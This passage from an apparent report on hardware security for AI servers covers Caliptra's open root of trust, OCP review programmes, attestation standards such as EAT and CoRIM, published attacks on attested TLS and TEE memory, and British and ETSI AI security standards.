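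## Caliptra: cloud companies write the specification for chips they buy

A customer who requests an accelerator's measurements has to trust the part of the chip that stores and signs them, called the root of trust. Chip makers have mostly designed this part themselves and kept the design private. In October 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that any manufacturer can build into its processors, accelerators or storage controllers. They launched it through the Open Compute Project (OCP), a non-profit in which data-centre operators and their suppliers share hardware designs. Shah (2022) reported in *Hardware Makers Standardize Server Chip Security With Caliptra* that the specification was free to license.

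Google and Microsoft, both very large buyers of chips, had wanted different roots of trust in their suppliers' products, according to SemiAnalysis' 2022 article *Caliptra*. AMD, which sold to both, apparently brought them together on one design. The project joined the CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation group for open hardware, in December 2022. The Open Compute Project (OCP) still publishes the main revisions of the specification.

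### What happens at power-on

The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes a start-up sequence that works roughly as follows:

1. The chip's fuses hold a random secret, unique to that chip, in encrypted form. Caliptra's hardware decrypts it, derives the chip's permanent identity key from it and erases the decrypted copy. Software never sees the secret.
2. Code in read-only memory checks the signature on Caliptra's own firmware and measures the firmware before running it.
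3. The same code combines the measurement with a secret from the previous stage to produce a new secret, and uses that to generate a new pair of signing keys. The previous stage's key signs a certificate for the new one.
4. The rest of the chip starts. Each piece of firmware measures the next and deposits the result in Caliptra before running it.
5. When a verifier asks for evidence, Caliptra signs the measurements.

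Step 3 can be written as

new secret = HMAC(old secret, firmware measurement ‖ security state)

HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret key. The security state records settings such as whether the chip is unlocked for debugging.

A TPM also records measurements, but it signs them with a key that stays the same when the firmware changes. Caliptra's signing key depends on Caliptra's firmware, so altered firmware gets a different key and cannot sign with the old one. After a security fix, the repaired firmware gets a key that the flawed version never had, and a verifier can stop accepting the old key.

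The design gives the chip's buyer some control. A cloud company can burn its own random values into the fuses, and Caliptra then derives a second identity from them. A thief who copied the factory secret before delivery cannot reproduce this identity. The buyer can also sign the firmware. If the fuses identify the buyer's key, Caliptra rejects firmware that only the manufacturer has signed, so the buyer can block the manufacturer's update.

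In step 4, Caliptra depends on the rest of the chip for accurate measurements. If the manufacturer's start-up code deposits a false measurement, Caliptra signs it. The specification lists this threat but gives no mitigation for it. It also excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package, and it recommends, but does not require, countermeasures against less invasive attacks, such as disturbing the voltage to make the chip skip a check. Like the TPM, Caliptra does not replace a TEE.

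### Publishing the circuit as well as the interface

The TPM standard and SPDM define commands and messages, and each manufacturer designs its own circuit to handle them. The Caliptra project instead publishes the firmware and the hardware code that design tools turn into a circuit, and it wants manufacturers to use both unchanged. SemiAnalysis quotes Microsoft engineer Bryan Kelly, who feared that companies would otherwise weaken the design by adding their own features.

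Outsiders can look for flaws in published code before anyone manufactures a chip. The security company NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra's firmware for Microsoft and confirmed that the developers had correctly fixed every problem in its report. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2025) described an attack on Caliptra's post-quantum signing hardware that used the chip's power consumption. Their paper appeared in January, three months before version 2.0, which included this hardware, was due. With a secret design, they would have had to wait for a finished product.

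Caspia Technologies (2026) scanned more than 300,000 lines of Caliptra's hardware code and reported 10 critical items and over 50 high-priority findings. Caspia sells the scanning tool, and its announcement does not show how many of the findings an attacker could exploit. A real flaw could still be serious, because every manufacturer that used the affected version would have copied it, and nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture.

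Buyers can look for the Caliptra trademark as evidence that a particular chip matches the published design. The project licenses the trademark, and Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* describes an outside audit for manufacturers that want to use it. The specification leaves security at the factory to the manufacturer.

Version 1.0 covered identity, measurement and attestation. Version 2.0 can also control how the whole chip starts and help it recover from corrupted firmware. It signs each certificate twice, once with an elliptic-curve algorithm and once with the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA, so a verifier that checks both signatures is protected if one algorithm fails. Version 2.1, released in October 2025, adds post-quantum key exchange and manages the encryption keys of storage drives. Microsoft and Google developed the storage feature with Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, according to CHIPS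 Alliance (2025).

The design has grown but is still small. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that it would take up less than one square millimetre on a chip made with 7-nanometre technology. Version 2.1 has about 1.64 million logic gates, 62% of them for cryptography and key handling (Bryankel, *Caliptra 2.1*, Microsoft blog, 2025).

### Who reviews the firmware

Cloud companies used to hire their own experts to audit suppliers' firmware. A manufacturer could go through several similar audits, and each buyer kept its results to itself. In 2023 Microsoft and Google worked with OCP to set up the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme, which lets buyers share one review.

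The manufacturer hires a review company from OCP's approved list. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe how NCC Group, one of these companies, carries out a review. The reviewer first works out who might attack the device and how, using the manufacturer's internal documents. It then examines the device at one of three levels, each of which includes the level before:

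- Scope 1 looks for flaws that let an attacker compromise a component from outside.
- Scope 2 adds attacks between the device's own components.
- Scope 3 adds physical attacks, such as disturbing the chip's power supply or measuring its emissions.

The manufacturer receives a detailed report, chooses which problems to fix and can ask for a retest. The reviewer then writes a short report, which the manufacturer has to publish if it wants to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement. The detailed report can stay private. The short report may list unresolved problems, because a S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result.

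The manufacturer also decides whether to publish a report, so the public reports probably make the industry look better than it is. A large buyer can insist on seeing a report before ordering, but a small one may see only what the manufacturer published. Like a FIPS 140 certificate, the endorsement covers one version, so the reviewer has to examine the changes before endorsing new firmware. The choice of scope matters because in one physical test NCC Group quickly showed that an attacker could plausibly bypass a chip's firmware checks.

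Microsoft's *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) presents the reviewers as independent of both manufacturers and cloud operators. The reviewers are separate companies, but the manufacturer hires them, and S.A.F.E. has no equivalent of the government officials who recheck a FIPS 140 laboratory's work. The programme leads listed in the Open Compute Project's *About OCP SAFE* all come from Google or Microsoft. Both companies have a strong interest in competent reviews because they install the devices themselves.

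In January 2026, OCP added a set of device requirements called S.O.L.I.D., because S.A.F.E. did not tell manufacturers what their devices had to do. S.O.L.I.D. requires post-quantum signatures on production firmware, protection against installing old versions, and hardware encryption of system memory, according to *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes the testing company Keysight's review service. A manufacturer declares which requirements its device meets, and the S.A.F.E. reviewer checks the declaration. If the device does not meet a requirement, the reviewer records whether the device is still secure.

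### Chips that contain Caliptra

Public evidence of Caliptra in finished products is thin. The named products with the clearest claims are all supporting parts of a server:

| Product | Function | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| ASPEED management chips | Let an operator control a server remotely | A supplier described them as existing products in October 2026 |
| ScaleFlux FC5116 | Controls a solid-state drive | Announced, with production planned for 2025 |
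| Axiado TCU | Controls and secures a server | Axiado announced that it had integrated Caliptra 1.0 |

The ASPEED claim comes from PUFsecurity (2026), which supplies the circuit that generates and stores a chip's unique secret. PUFsecurity gives no sales figures. TechPowerUp reported that ScaleFlux called its controller the first of its kind with Caliptra. ScaleFlux's production plan does not show that any drives shipped. The claim about Axiado's integration comes from Axiado's own announcement. These sources do not show how many data centres use these chips, or whether anyone checks the evidence the chips produce.

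The evidence is weaker for the chips that run AI models. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that Google and Microsoft aimed to put Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after. Microsoft's 2025 post mentions "broad adoption" but names no processor or accelerator. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* describes a new root of trust with post-quantum algorithms and protection against side-channel attacks. Caliptra has both features, but AMD could also have included them in its own design. Taking part in the project doesn't show that a company ships the design either. SK hynix published a S.A.F.E. report on a storage drive in 2023, and Microsoft called the company a key adopter of Caliptra, but neither fact establishes that the drive contained Caliptra.

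### Which buyers ask for it

In 2022, SemiAnalysis predicted from conversations with engineers that Google and Microsoft would require Caliptra in every processor, networking chip and storage controller supplied to their data centres. The contracts that would confirm this are private.

S.O.L.I.D. provides better public evidence of what buyers want. Tetrel, which helped develop it and sells S.A.F.E. reviews, describes it as the minimum that cloud companies expect of the devices they buy. For servers, it requires a dedicated root of trust and names Caliptra as the preferred one. A supplier can therefore meet the requirement with another design, but may have to persuade the buyer that it is as good. The requirement is weaker than Microsoft's TPM rule for Windows 11, which allowed different designs but required all of them to implement TPM 2.0.

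Buyers can also require a version of a standard before it is finished. S.O.L.I.D. calls for firmware measurements through SPDM 1.5 or later. Seven months after S.O.L.I.D. was released, CHIPS Alliance (2026) described a device-identity feature as "anticipated for addition in SPDM 1.5", which suggests that DMTF had not finished that version.

### Do buyers move faster?

Caliptra's founders had a complete specification and working code in less than two years, according to Govindhtech News' *Caliptra OCP improves data centre chip security* (2024). The TPM took about four years to reach its first widely deployed version and six more to gain ISO approval. Version 2.0 of Caliptra was due in April 2025, only eight months after NIST published the ML-DSA standard.

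Part of this speed came from work that slower organisations had already done. Caliptra uses NIST's algorithms and the Trusted Computing Group's method of deriving identities from firmware. PCI-SIG, a much larger consortium, also wrote TDISP in about two years.

The advantage of faster drafting mostly disappeared when companies had to make chips. In April 2024, Govindhtech News reported that the first chips with Caliptra would go on sale in 2026, although ScaleFlux planned to start production in 2025. That is three to four years from announcement to product, about as long as TDISP took. Chip makers still have to fit a new block into a design, test it and manufacture it, so drafting the specification faster shortens only part of the work.

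Each manufacturer also has to get its own product certified, although the Caliptra project describes its design as ready for FIPS 140-3. Samsung engineers planned a talk for October 2026 on the gaps between Caliptra's storage feature and the FIPS requirements. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* describes a Rambus product that puts memory, drivers and protection against physical attacks around an unmodified Caliptra core. Small chip makers get the core for free, but may still have to buy such a product or develop the missing parts themselves.

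### Four companies with a vote

Anyone can attend Caliptra's meetings, contribute code or use the design, but decisions are less open. According to a CHIPS Alliance presentation, *Caliptra* (2025), the technical committee consists of the four founders, and major technical issues need a three-quarters vote. A major change therefore needs the support of three founders. Google and Microsoft can block one together, but they need AMD or NVIDIA to pass one. The committee also controls governance and trademark licensing.

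A smaller chip maker has no vote on a design that its largest customers may expect it to use. Governments have no vote either, whereas Germany could oppose TPM 2.0 at ISO. The open licence limits the harm because the founders cannot withhold the design from a competitor in the way that Chinese companies could withhold WAPI's secret cipher. A dissatisfied company can also copy and change the code, but it might then lose the right to use the Caliptra trademark, and Google and Microsoft would not have to buy chips that use the changed version.

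The objection is therefore stronger about the effect on suppliers than about the security of the design, which outsiders can inspect and criticise. It would be stronger still if S.O.L.I.D. changed "preferred" to "required", because suppliers with a sound alternative would then lose sales under a rule they had no vote on.

Large buyers are extending the approach to other hardware. In 2026 Marvell announced that it was working with Microsoft and Oracle, through OCP, on an open specification for a module that stores encryption keys inside each server. The three companies will write the specification, but they chose FIPS 140-3 level 3 as the module's security target, so manufacturers will still depend on the government's testing programme.

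## Attestation: the IETF, the Confidential Computing Consortium and vendors' own formats

Caliptra can sign a chip's measurements, but someone still has to check the signature, compare the measurements with reference values and decide whether to trust the machine. This checking is the least settled part of hardware security for AI. Chip makers already sell processors and GPUs with encrypted memory, but each uses its own format and certificates to report on its hardware. The IETF has published a common vocabulary and token, but in November 2026 it was still working on a common format for reference values. That year, researchers also reported a weakness in the way several products combine attestation with an encrypted connection.

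### Nine reports from one server

Suppose a developer rents a server with an AMD processor and eight NVIDIA GPUs. The confidential virtual machine on the processor produces one attestation report, and each GPU produces another. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a draft from the research organisation MITRE, treat a failure by any one GPU as a failure of the whole machine. The developer therefore has nine reports to check. An Intel processor would leave the number the same but change the report, the certificates and the reference values:

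| | AMD processor | Intel processor | NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | SEV-SNP attestation report | TDX quote | GPU attestation report |
| What signs it | A key specific to the chip and its firmware version | The quoting enclave, a protected program on the server | The GPU's root of trust |
| Root certificate | AMD's | Intel's | NVIDIA's |
| Main reference values | Launch measurement of the virtual machine, minimum firmware versions | Launch measurement of the virtual machine, minimum firmware versions | Minimum firmware and driver versions, confidential mode switched on |
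| Manufacturer's online service | Key Distribution Service, which supplies certificates | Trust Authority, which checks evidence | Remote Attestation Service, which checks evidence and issues a token |

The developer also needs reference values for the operating system and the model-serving program, which usually come from other suppliers.

Nine valid reports do not prove that all the parts belong to the same server, because a dishonest operator could send the processor's report from one machine and GPU reports from another. To prevent this, MITRE's draft derives the challenge for each GPU from the same inputs as the processor's challenge, such as the verifier's random number and the public key of the network connection. The verifier can recalculate the GPU's challenge and reject a report that contains a different one.

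The developer must also choose who checks the attestation. Anyone can check AMD's or Intel's signatures directly against the manufacturer's root certificate, which requires trusting only the manufacturer. This takes expertise, so developers may prefer a ready-made service. If the cloud company runs that service, the developer relies on the company to vouch for its own server. If the chip maker runs it, the developer relies on the chip maker to operate an online service securely as well as to make a sound chip. A developer can combine these approaches for one server, for example by checking the processor directly and using NVIDIA's service for the GPUs.

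Spina and colleagues only require each supplier to disclose which arrangement it uses and do not rank the arrangements. That is reasonable for a general framework, but a developer who fears the cloud company has much less reason to use attestation if that company runs the verifier.

Software companies have to support these different formats. Cocos AI is a platform on which several organisations can analyse data without showing it to each other. It labels evidence from AMD, Intel and Microsoft Azure machines differently and uses the label to choose a verifier, according to Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina in *TLS and TEEs*.

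### The IETF's three documents

RFC 9334, an informational IETF document, defines the roles of verifier and relying party and describes two routes for evidence. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and presents that result to the relying party. NIST's prototype works roughly this way, with Intel's service issuing the result. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the relying party, which has a verifier check it. Cocos AI uses this model and runs the verifier on the customer's computer.

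The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is one of the data formats that RFC 9334 leaves to other documents. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines it as a set of claims about a device that a relying party can use to decide how far to trust the device. A claim is a named value, such as the verifier's challenge or whether the chip's debugging functions are switched on. The IETF (2025) published the format as RFC 9711 on 30 April 2025 with the status of Proposed Standard, which is the first level of its standards track and normally enough for companies to build products.

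NVIDIA's attestation service already issues its results as EATs. The shared format makes them easier to read, but a token can use either of two encodings, and the format does not make different vendors' claims comparable. A verifier that knows only AMD's firmware, for example, cannot interpret NVIDIA's claim about a driver version. Cocos AI also still receives processor reports in AMD's and Intel's own formats.

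*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a format, CoRIM, for describing to a verifier what a good machine looks like. No single company has all of this information. The chip maker knows its firmware, the server maker its circuit board and the software company its operating system. Each supplier can therefore sign a manifest for its own part, and the verifier combines them.

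A hash has to match exactly, so a verifier that relies on hashes needs a new reference value after every firmware update. CoRIM can also express a minimum security version. If the minimum is 7, a chip that reports version 9 passes and one that reports version 6 fails. The manifest can carry endorsements too, which are facts the chip cannot report about itself, such as a test result or a certification. A relying party could then automatically refuse firmware that had not passed a particular test.

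The example verifier in the draft works in four phases. It first checks the incoming documents and converts them to a common form. In the other three phases, it builds a set of accepted statements about the machine, using only sources that the verifier's owner considers credible for each statement. The draft leaves that judgement to the owner's policy, so two verifiers with the same manifests can reach different conclusions.

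CoRIM has taken a long time. In August 2022 the IETF (2022) asked its attestation working group whether to adopt an earlier draft. Version 12, dated 1 November 2026, was still in the group's last call for comments, after which it needs wider approval. Caliptra took less than two years, though its founders had to agree only on one design for their own chips, not on a way to describe everyone's. CoRIM's five authors include employees of NVIDIA, Arm and Huawei, but none lists AMD or Intel as an employer. This does not show that either company opposes the format, but their support matters because they make most server processors.

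Open-source tools had also diverged. In a mentorship project for the Confidential Computing Consortium, Harsh Vardhan Mahawar mapped three of them, Keylime, Veraison and JANE, to the IETF's model to see whether they were "speaking the same language".

Finishing CoRIM would make reference values easier to publish, but it would not give reluctant manufacturers a reason to publish them.

### Frameworks for complicated machines and for long-running ones

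The Trusted Computing Group and MITRE both published drafts in 2026 that build on the IETF's architecture. The Trusted Computing Group's draft, *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), deals mainly with machines made of many components. It assumes that some components cannot attest, so a verifier needs a model of which components a machine contains and how they connect.

The framework's example shows how trust reaches an application's key:

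1. The maker of the root of trust signs an endorsement that the root is securely built into the machine and protects its own key.
2. The root signs evidence about the firmware that takes measurements.
3. That firmware signs evidence about the application and its key.

If any of these is missing, the relying party has no firm basis for trusting what the application signs. The framework also distinguishes a product line's identity from a single unit's. Eight identical GPUs can share one manifest of reference values, but the verifier needs to tell them apart to detect an operator submitting one GPU's evidence twice.

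The Trusted Computing Group concedes that automated checks cannot verify everything. Confidence in the root of trust depends on design reviews, factory audits and physical security, which a verifier cannot inspect remotely.

MITRE's draft observes that most attestation checks a machine when it starts and assumes that nothing changes afterwards, although an intruder could take over the operating system an hour later. Version 0.9.6, which MITRE wrote with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary, divides evidence into three layers: the hardware and firmware, the software loaded onto the machine, and what the software does while it runs, such as starting unexpected programs or connecting to unfamiliar addresses. By default, the runtime checks happen every 60 seconds.

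The customer cannot run such checks from outside, because a confidential virtual machine hides its memory. MITRE therefore puts the program that evaluates the evidence inside the TEE or next to it, and sends out only signed results. This keeps private data in and avoids exporting gigabytes of memory every minute, but the customer must also trust that program. The draft protects its reference values by separating the platform vendor's from the tenant's, so a tenant's administrator with valid credentials cannot approve a modified operating system.

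A hardware failure leads to immediate loss of trust, but odd application behaviour can trigger only an alert while the operator is still learning what is normal. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder who stays within normal behaviour will not trigger either response.

| Document | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 9334 | Roles and routes for evidence | Published, informational |
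| EAT (RFC 9711) | Token for claims about a device | Published, Proposed Standard |
| CoRIM | Reference values and endorsements | Draft 12, in working-group last call |
| Trusted Computing Group framework, Part 2 | Composition of machines, arrangement of verifiers | Draft for public review, March 2026 |
| MITRE framework 0.9.6 | Which evidence to check, how often, and how to combine the verdicts | Draft for public review, May 2026 |

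The drafts complement each other more than they compete, but neither gives buyers much to require of suppliers yet. The Trusted Computing Group tells readers not to design products from its text. MITRE's section on GPUs, the part most specific to AI servers, is informative (non-binding) because manufacturers' designs are still changing. The rule about shared challenges is in that section, so a supplier could claim to follow the framework without preventing an operator from mixing reports.

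### The flaw in attested TLS

A sound attestation report protects customers only if their data goes to the machine that produced the report. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, creates the connection, and "attested TLS" adds the hardware's evidence to it. Several products send this evidence during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys.

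In January 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet told the IETF that every design of this kind they had analysed was weak. The evidence proved that a genuine TEE existed but did not tie it firmly enough to the encrypted session, so in a relay attack a customer could accept evidence from that TEE while connected to another machine. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that all seven methods of tying the TEE to the session failed. The researchers used ProVerif, which searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The affected software included Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and a demonstration project at the Confidential Computing Consortium.

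Cocos AI's developers accepted the finding and planned a fix, but noted that an attacker must first obtain a temporary private key that the TEE is supposed to keep secret, and be able to intercept the connection. Miladinovic and colleagues argue that their product still verifies the machine's firmware and software, because the attack does not let anyone forge the hardware's report. Sardar and colleagues reply that the key might leak without a physical attack, for example if faulty software generated predictable random numbers. Both are right, but customers add attestation partly to guard against such failures, and here it would not have helped.

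OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the public record of the flaw in Cocos AI, scores its severity at 7.5 out of 10, although it rates the attack as complex. Sardar and colleagues compare this score with lower ones for other attacks on confidential computing and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links. The comparison is misleading for physical attacks. TEE.fail, which they list, has no score because the chip makers exclude physical attacks from what they promise to prevent, so the missing score doesn't indicate how much damage the attack can do.

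The finding changed standards work within months. According to Sardar and colleagues, the consortium's demonstration code was archived on 22 July, and the IETF draft behind it was withdrawn the next day. In September, the company Privasys switched from attesting during the handshake to attesting after it. Edgeless Systems published two security advisories, but in September Sardar and colleagues still considered both its product and Meta's vulnerable.

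Attesting after the handshake lets the evidence refer to the keys that the session uses. But the encrypted connection then exists before the customer knows what is at the other end, so the customer's software must hold back sensitive data until the check succeeds. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the research discredits one construction, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna sells a product that it says already avoids the flaw, but its distinction is correct.

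Agreeing on a replacement is harder. Sardar and colleagues say that a successor to the withdrawn draft has the same weakness in its handshake, and that the check it adds afterwards makes the earlier one unnecessary. According to an IETF draft on use cases, most of the examples come from companies that plan to deploy the technology, so the working group is under some pressure to finish. It also has a new reason to be careful, because the security company Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system without formal methods and did not find the relay attack. SC Media UK reports that the group is now incorporating formal verification into its standards.

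### Physical attacks on memory

In 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that used a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The first two worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 and to current Intel and AMD processors. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* puts the cost of the equipment at $1,000.

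The researchers' most serious result for attestation was extracting attestation keys. Someone who holds such a key can sign a report that looks genuine to a verifier, wherever the workload runs. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the attack also broke attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, because a GPU's protection depends on the confidential virtual machine that controls it. The IETF's formats would not help, because the false evidence would be correctly formatted and signed.

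The manufacturers did not dispute the results. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for a mitigation because it considers physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel likewise left its earlier statement on such attacks unchanged. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, but these would probably be expensive, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reports that nobody had evidence of a real attack.

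The Confidential Computing Consortium considers this kind of eavesdropping in scope, but Intel, a founding member, does not. The consortium lets vendors differ, so Intel has not broken a rule. However, a purchasing standard that required only "an attested TEE" would allow a product whose maker declines to defend it against a $1,000 device.

Who has access to the building therefore matters as much as the chip. An outsider would have to get into a guarded data centre, but a cloud company's own technicians already work there. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, advises users who face such threats not to use shared infrastructure from a provider they cannot trust. It recommends using confidential computing as extra protection on dedicated hardware, which is close to the opposite of how the industry usually markets it.

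*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a volunteer working group, including people at Google, that tried to improve Intel's attestation system. The group formed after a November 2024 talk about why the location of a TEE matters. It "fizzled" when several members moved on to other work, before the 2025 attacks made the problem urgent.

### Who pays for the consortium and who votes

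The Confidential Computing Consortium promotes confidential computing and hosts open-source projects. It began in October 2019 with seven premier members: Alibaba, Arm, Google Cloud, Huawei, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. The Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Consortium Establishes Formation with Founding Members and Open Governance Structure* (2019) also names Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and several smaller companies as general members. American and Chinese rivals therefore belonged to it from the start. More recently, the consortium has listed NVIDIA's chief architect for confidential computing as vice chair of its board, and a TikTok researcher as the representative of another premier member.

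A premier member of the Confidential Computing Consortium pays $60,000 a year and appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical advisory council. A general member pays between $5,000 and $30,000, depending on its number of employees. Under the founding rules in the consortium's *CCC Overview* (2023), general members elected one board representative for every ten of them, up to three. Governments, universities and non-profits can join free as associates, but have no vote of their own on the board.

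The founders planned an annual budget of slightly more than $650,000. Fees from seven premier members would have covered $420,000, nearly two-thirds of it. These are small sums for such large companies. The consortium's influence comes mostly from defining the field and speaking for it.

### What the definition leaves out

The consortium last revised its definition of confidential computing in November 2022. The definition requires a TEE to keep data secret, but doesn't require it to keep code secret. It therefore covers model weights that a program loads as data, but not weights built into the program itself.

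Several other techniques fall outside it:

- **Homomorphic encryption** computes on encrypted data without special hardware.
- **Secure multiparty computation** divides a calculation among several parties so that none of them sees all the data.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs** let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.
- **Software isolation with a hardware witness** uses a chip such as a TPM to sign measurements, while ordinary software keeps the workloads apart.

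The Confidential Computing Consortium explicitly excluded the last technique in its *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*. It explained that "hardware-based" means the hardware provides the isolation rather than only reporting on it.

The boundary makes technical sense because cryptographic methods and hardware enclaves rest on different assumptions and differ in speed, so a single label would confuse buyers. ACM Queue also separates the two and applies the name "confidential computing" to the hardware. Still, the name has commercial value, because "confidential" describes what customers want and the definition reserves the word for one way of providing it.

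ABI Research's *Confidential Computing Consortium Sets the Scene* criticised the consortium instead for not mentioning an existing TEE specification from GlobalPlatform, another industry body, and not writing its own. This left room for argument about what counted as a TEE. A definition can determine which products may use the name, but laboratories need a specification to test them against.

### Asking governments for a standard

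In 2026 the consortium tried to give its definition official force. It answered NIST's questions about the security of AI agents, and on 27 February it responded to a British call for information on secure AI infrastructure. It also made "Regulators & Standards Bodies" one of its four strategic priorities. In the newsletter that announced these priorities, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) said it hoped every organisation in the world would adopt the technology.

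The Confidential Computing Consortium's submission to NIST asked the US government to define a "Confidential AI" standard, with a level at which the AI provider would be technically unable to see its users' data. The consortium predicted that this would encourage government and defence buyers to adopt AI, and asked the government to work closely with it on the standard.

If federal agencies then bought only AI services that met such a level, the consortium's members would have an advantage. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA already make suitable hardware, and Google and Microsoft rent it out. An AI company whose accelerators had no TEE would have to replace them or give up those customers. Homomorphic encryption could in principle pass the proposed test, which concerns the result, but it is not yet practical for large models. Elsewhere the submission calls remote attestation a requirement, which would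 favour TEEs even if another method became fast enough.

One sentence on keys could also favour the consortium's members. The consortium wants AI agents that make payments to hold their keys in "FIPS 140-3 validated HSMs or TEEs". If "validated" applies only to HSMs (hardware security modules), their makers would have to pass a government test that TEE makers could skip. A regulator that adopted the idea would first need to clarify the wording.

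In its British submission, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) concentrated on compatibility, recommending research on attestation reports that work across AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA hardware. It also said that regulation was increasingly driving adoption, citing the European Union's AI Act and rules on the resilience of financial firms, as well as British data-protection law. It did not identify a provision in any of them that requires confidential computing. A regulated company may well find the technology useful for compliance without being legally required to use it.

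The advice still has a sound basis. A contract cannot stop a dishonest administrator from copying a model, and releasing the key only after attestation replaces part of the contract's promise with a technical check. The *Technology brief* from the Swiss NCSC, a government agency that does not sell chips, also finds the technology particularly promising in the cloud but warns that users must trust the hardware supplier. RAND had also recommended the technology.

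Some of the proposals also run against members' narrow interests, since compatible reports would make it easier for a customer to leave NVIDIA or Intel for a competitor. The consortium told NIST about limitations that a pure sales document would have left out. It said that standards for assigning an accelerator to a protected workload were incomplete, that TEEs do not fully protect against physical attacks, and that they prevent common forms of security monitoring, which read a program's memory from outside.

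The weakest claim in the NIST submission is that sensitive work can move to the cloud "even without trusting the cloud provider". After TEE.fail, that claim holds against an administrator with only software access, but not against a technician who can attach a device to the memory bus. To use the proposal, a government would have to specify which of these people each confidentiality level is meant to stop and who runs the verifier.

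It would also have to avoid requiring a specific protocol too early. The same submission urged that every exchange between AI agents use attestation, "such as attested TLS", while acknowledging that existing protocols varied in quality and had known weaknesses. If NIST had immediately made that example a requirement, agencies might have had to buy the kind of design that the consortium's own project abandoned in July.

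## Britain, ETSI and the European Union: from code of practice to procurement and law

When the Confidential Computing Consortium was asking governments for a standard on confidential AI, Britain already had one on AI security in general. Britain published a voluntary code of practice in January 2025, and within a year it had become a European Standard. Its status rose at each step, but no version set requirements for hardware. In May 2026 ETSI, the standards body Britain chose for this work, published a separate specification for the servers that run AI. It requires some hardware security, but most of what confidential computing needs is optional. EU law could give standards like these much more force, but it had not done so for either text by late 2026.

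### From British code to European Standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles on subjects ranging from staff training to the disposal of old models. Like standards bodies, it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The code is voluntary, so its requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow it.

The UK government intended from the start to turn the code into an international standard. According to *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of the 116 respondents to the question supported this plan and 11% opposed it. Some opponents saw no need for a new standard, while others wanted mandatory rules immediately. The government declined to make the code mandatory, citing the support for its plan. It chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process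 is usually fast.

In April 2025, less than three months after Britain published the code, ETSI released a technical specification based on it, TS 104 223. ETSI (2025) counted 72 provisions under the 13 principles. National standards bodies then had from September to December to vote on a version with higher status, the European Standard EN 304 223. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026 (ETSI, 2026).

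As a result of the vote, national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. A company selling AI across Europe should therefore face one baseline instead of several. It can still ignore that baseline, because national adoption does not make a standard compulsory.

The wording hardly changed as the code became a European Standard. Under the code's only provision on protecting model weights, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" for weights that "could be confidential". The standard repeats that sentence word for word.

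### A security standard without hardware

No provision in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the full text of EN 304 223, mentions hardware, secure boot, a trusted execution environment (TEE) or attestation. The closest provisions deal with software and administration. Developers must use technical controls to separate the environments in which they build and tune models. They must also publish cryptographic hashes of any model components they share. A hash lets a customer confirm that it received the right model, but does not hide the model from the server's owner.

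"Proportionate protections" could include confidential computing, but a developer could equally argue that passwords and disk encryption are proportionate, and the standard gives an assessor little basis for disagreeing. ETSI has a companion specification, TS 104 216, for assessing AI systems against EN 304 223, but an assessor cannot fail a system for lacking something the standard doesn't require.

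There is a reasonable case for this approach. The standard applies to almost every deployed AI system, including systems from small companies that adapt a freely available model and have no secret weights. When the government consulted on the code, 45% of those who answered thought it had enough detail and 32% did not. The government decided against adding more provisions because it did not want the code to be prescriptive. It instead hired the company Kainos to write an implementation guide. This guide was also to form the basis of an ETSI guide, according to the UK government's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025).

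### What Britain told Parliament about procurement

In May 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government had assessed the use of independent security assurance and red-team testing, in which testers imitate attackers, when public bodies buy AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology answered on 11 June. The text, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers procurement in three statements:

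- EN 304 223 "will help" the government take a secure approach to using AI. This is a prediction, and it sets no condition for suppliers.
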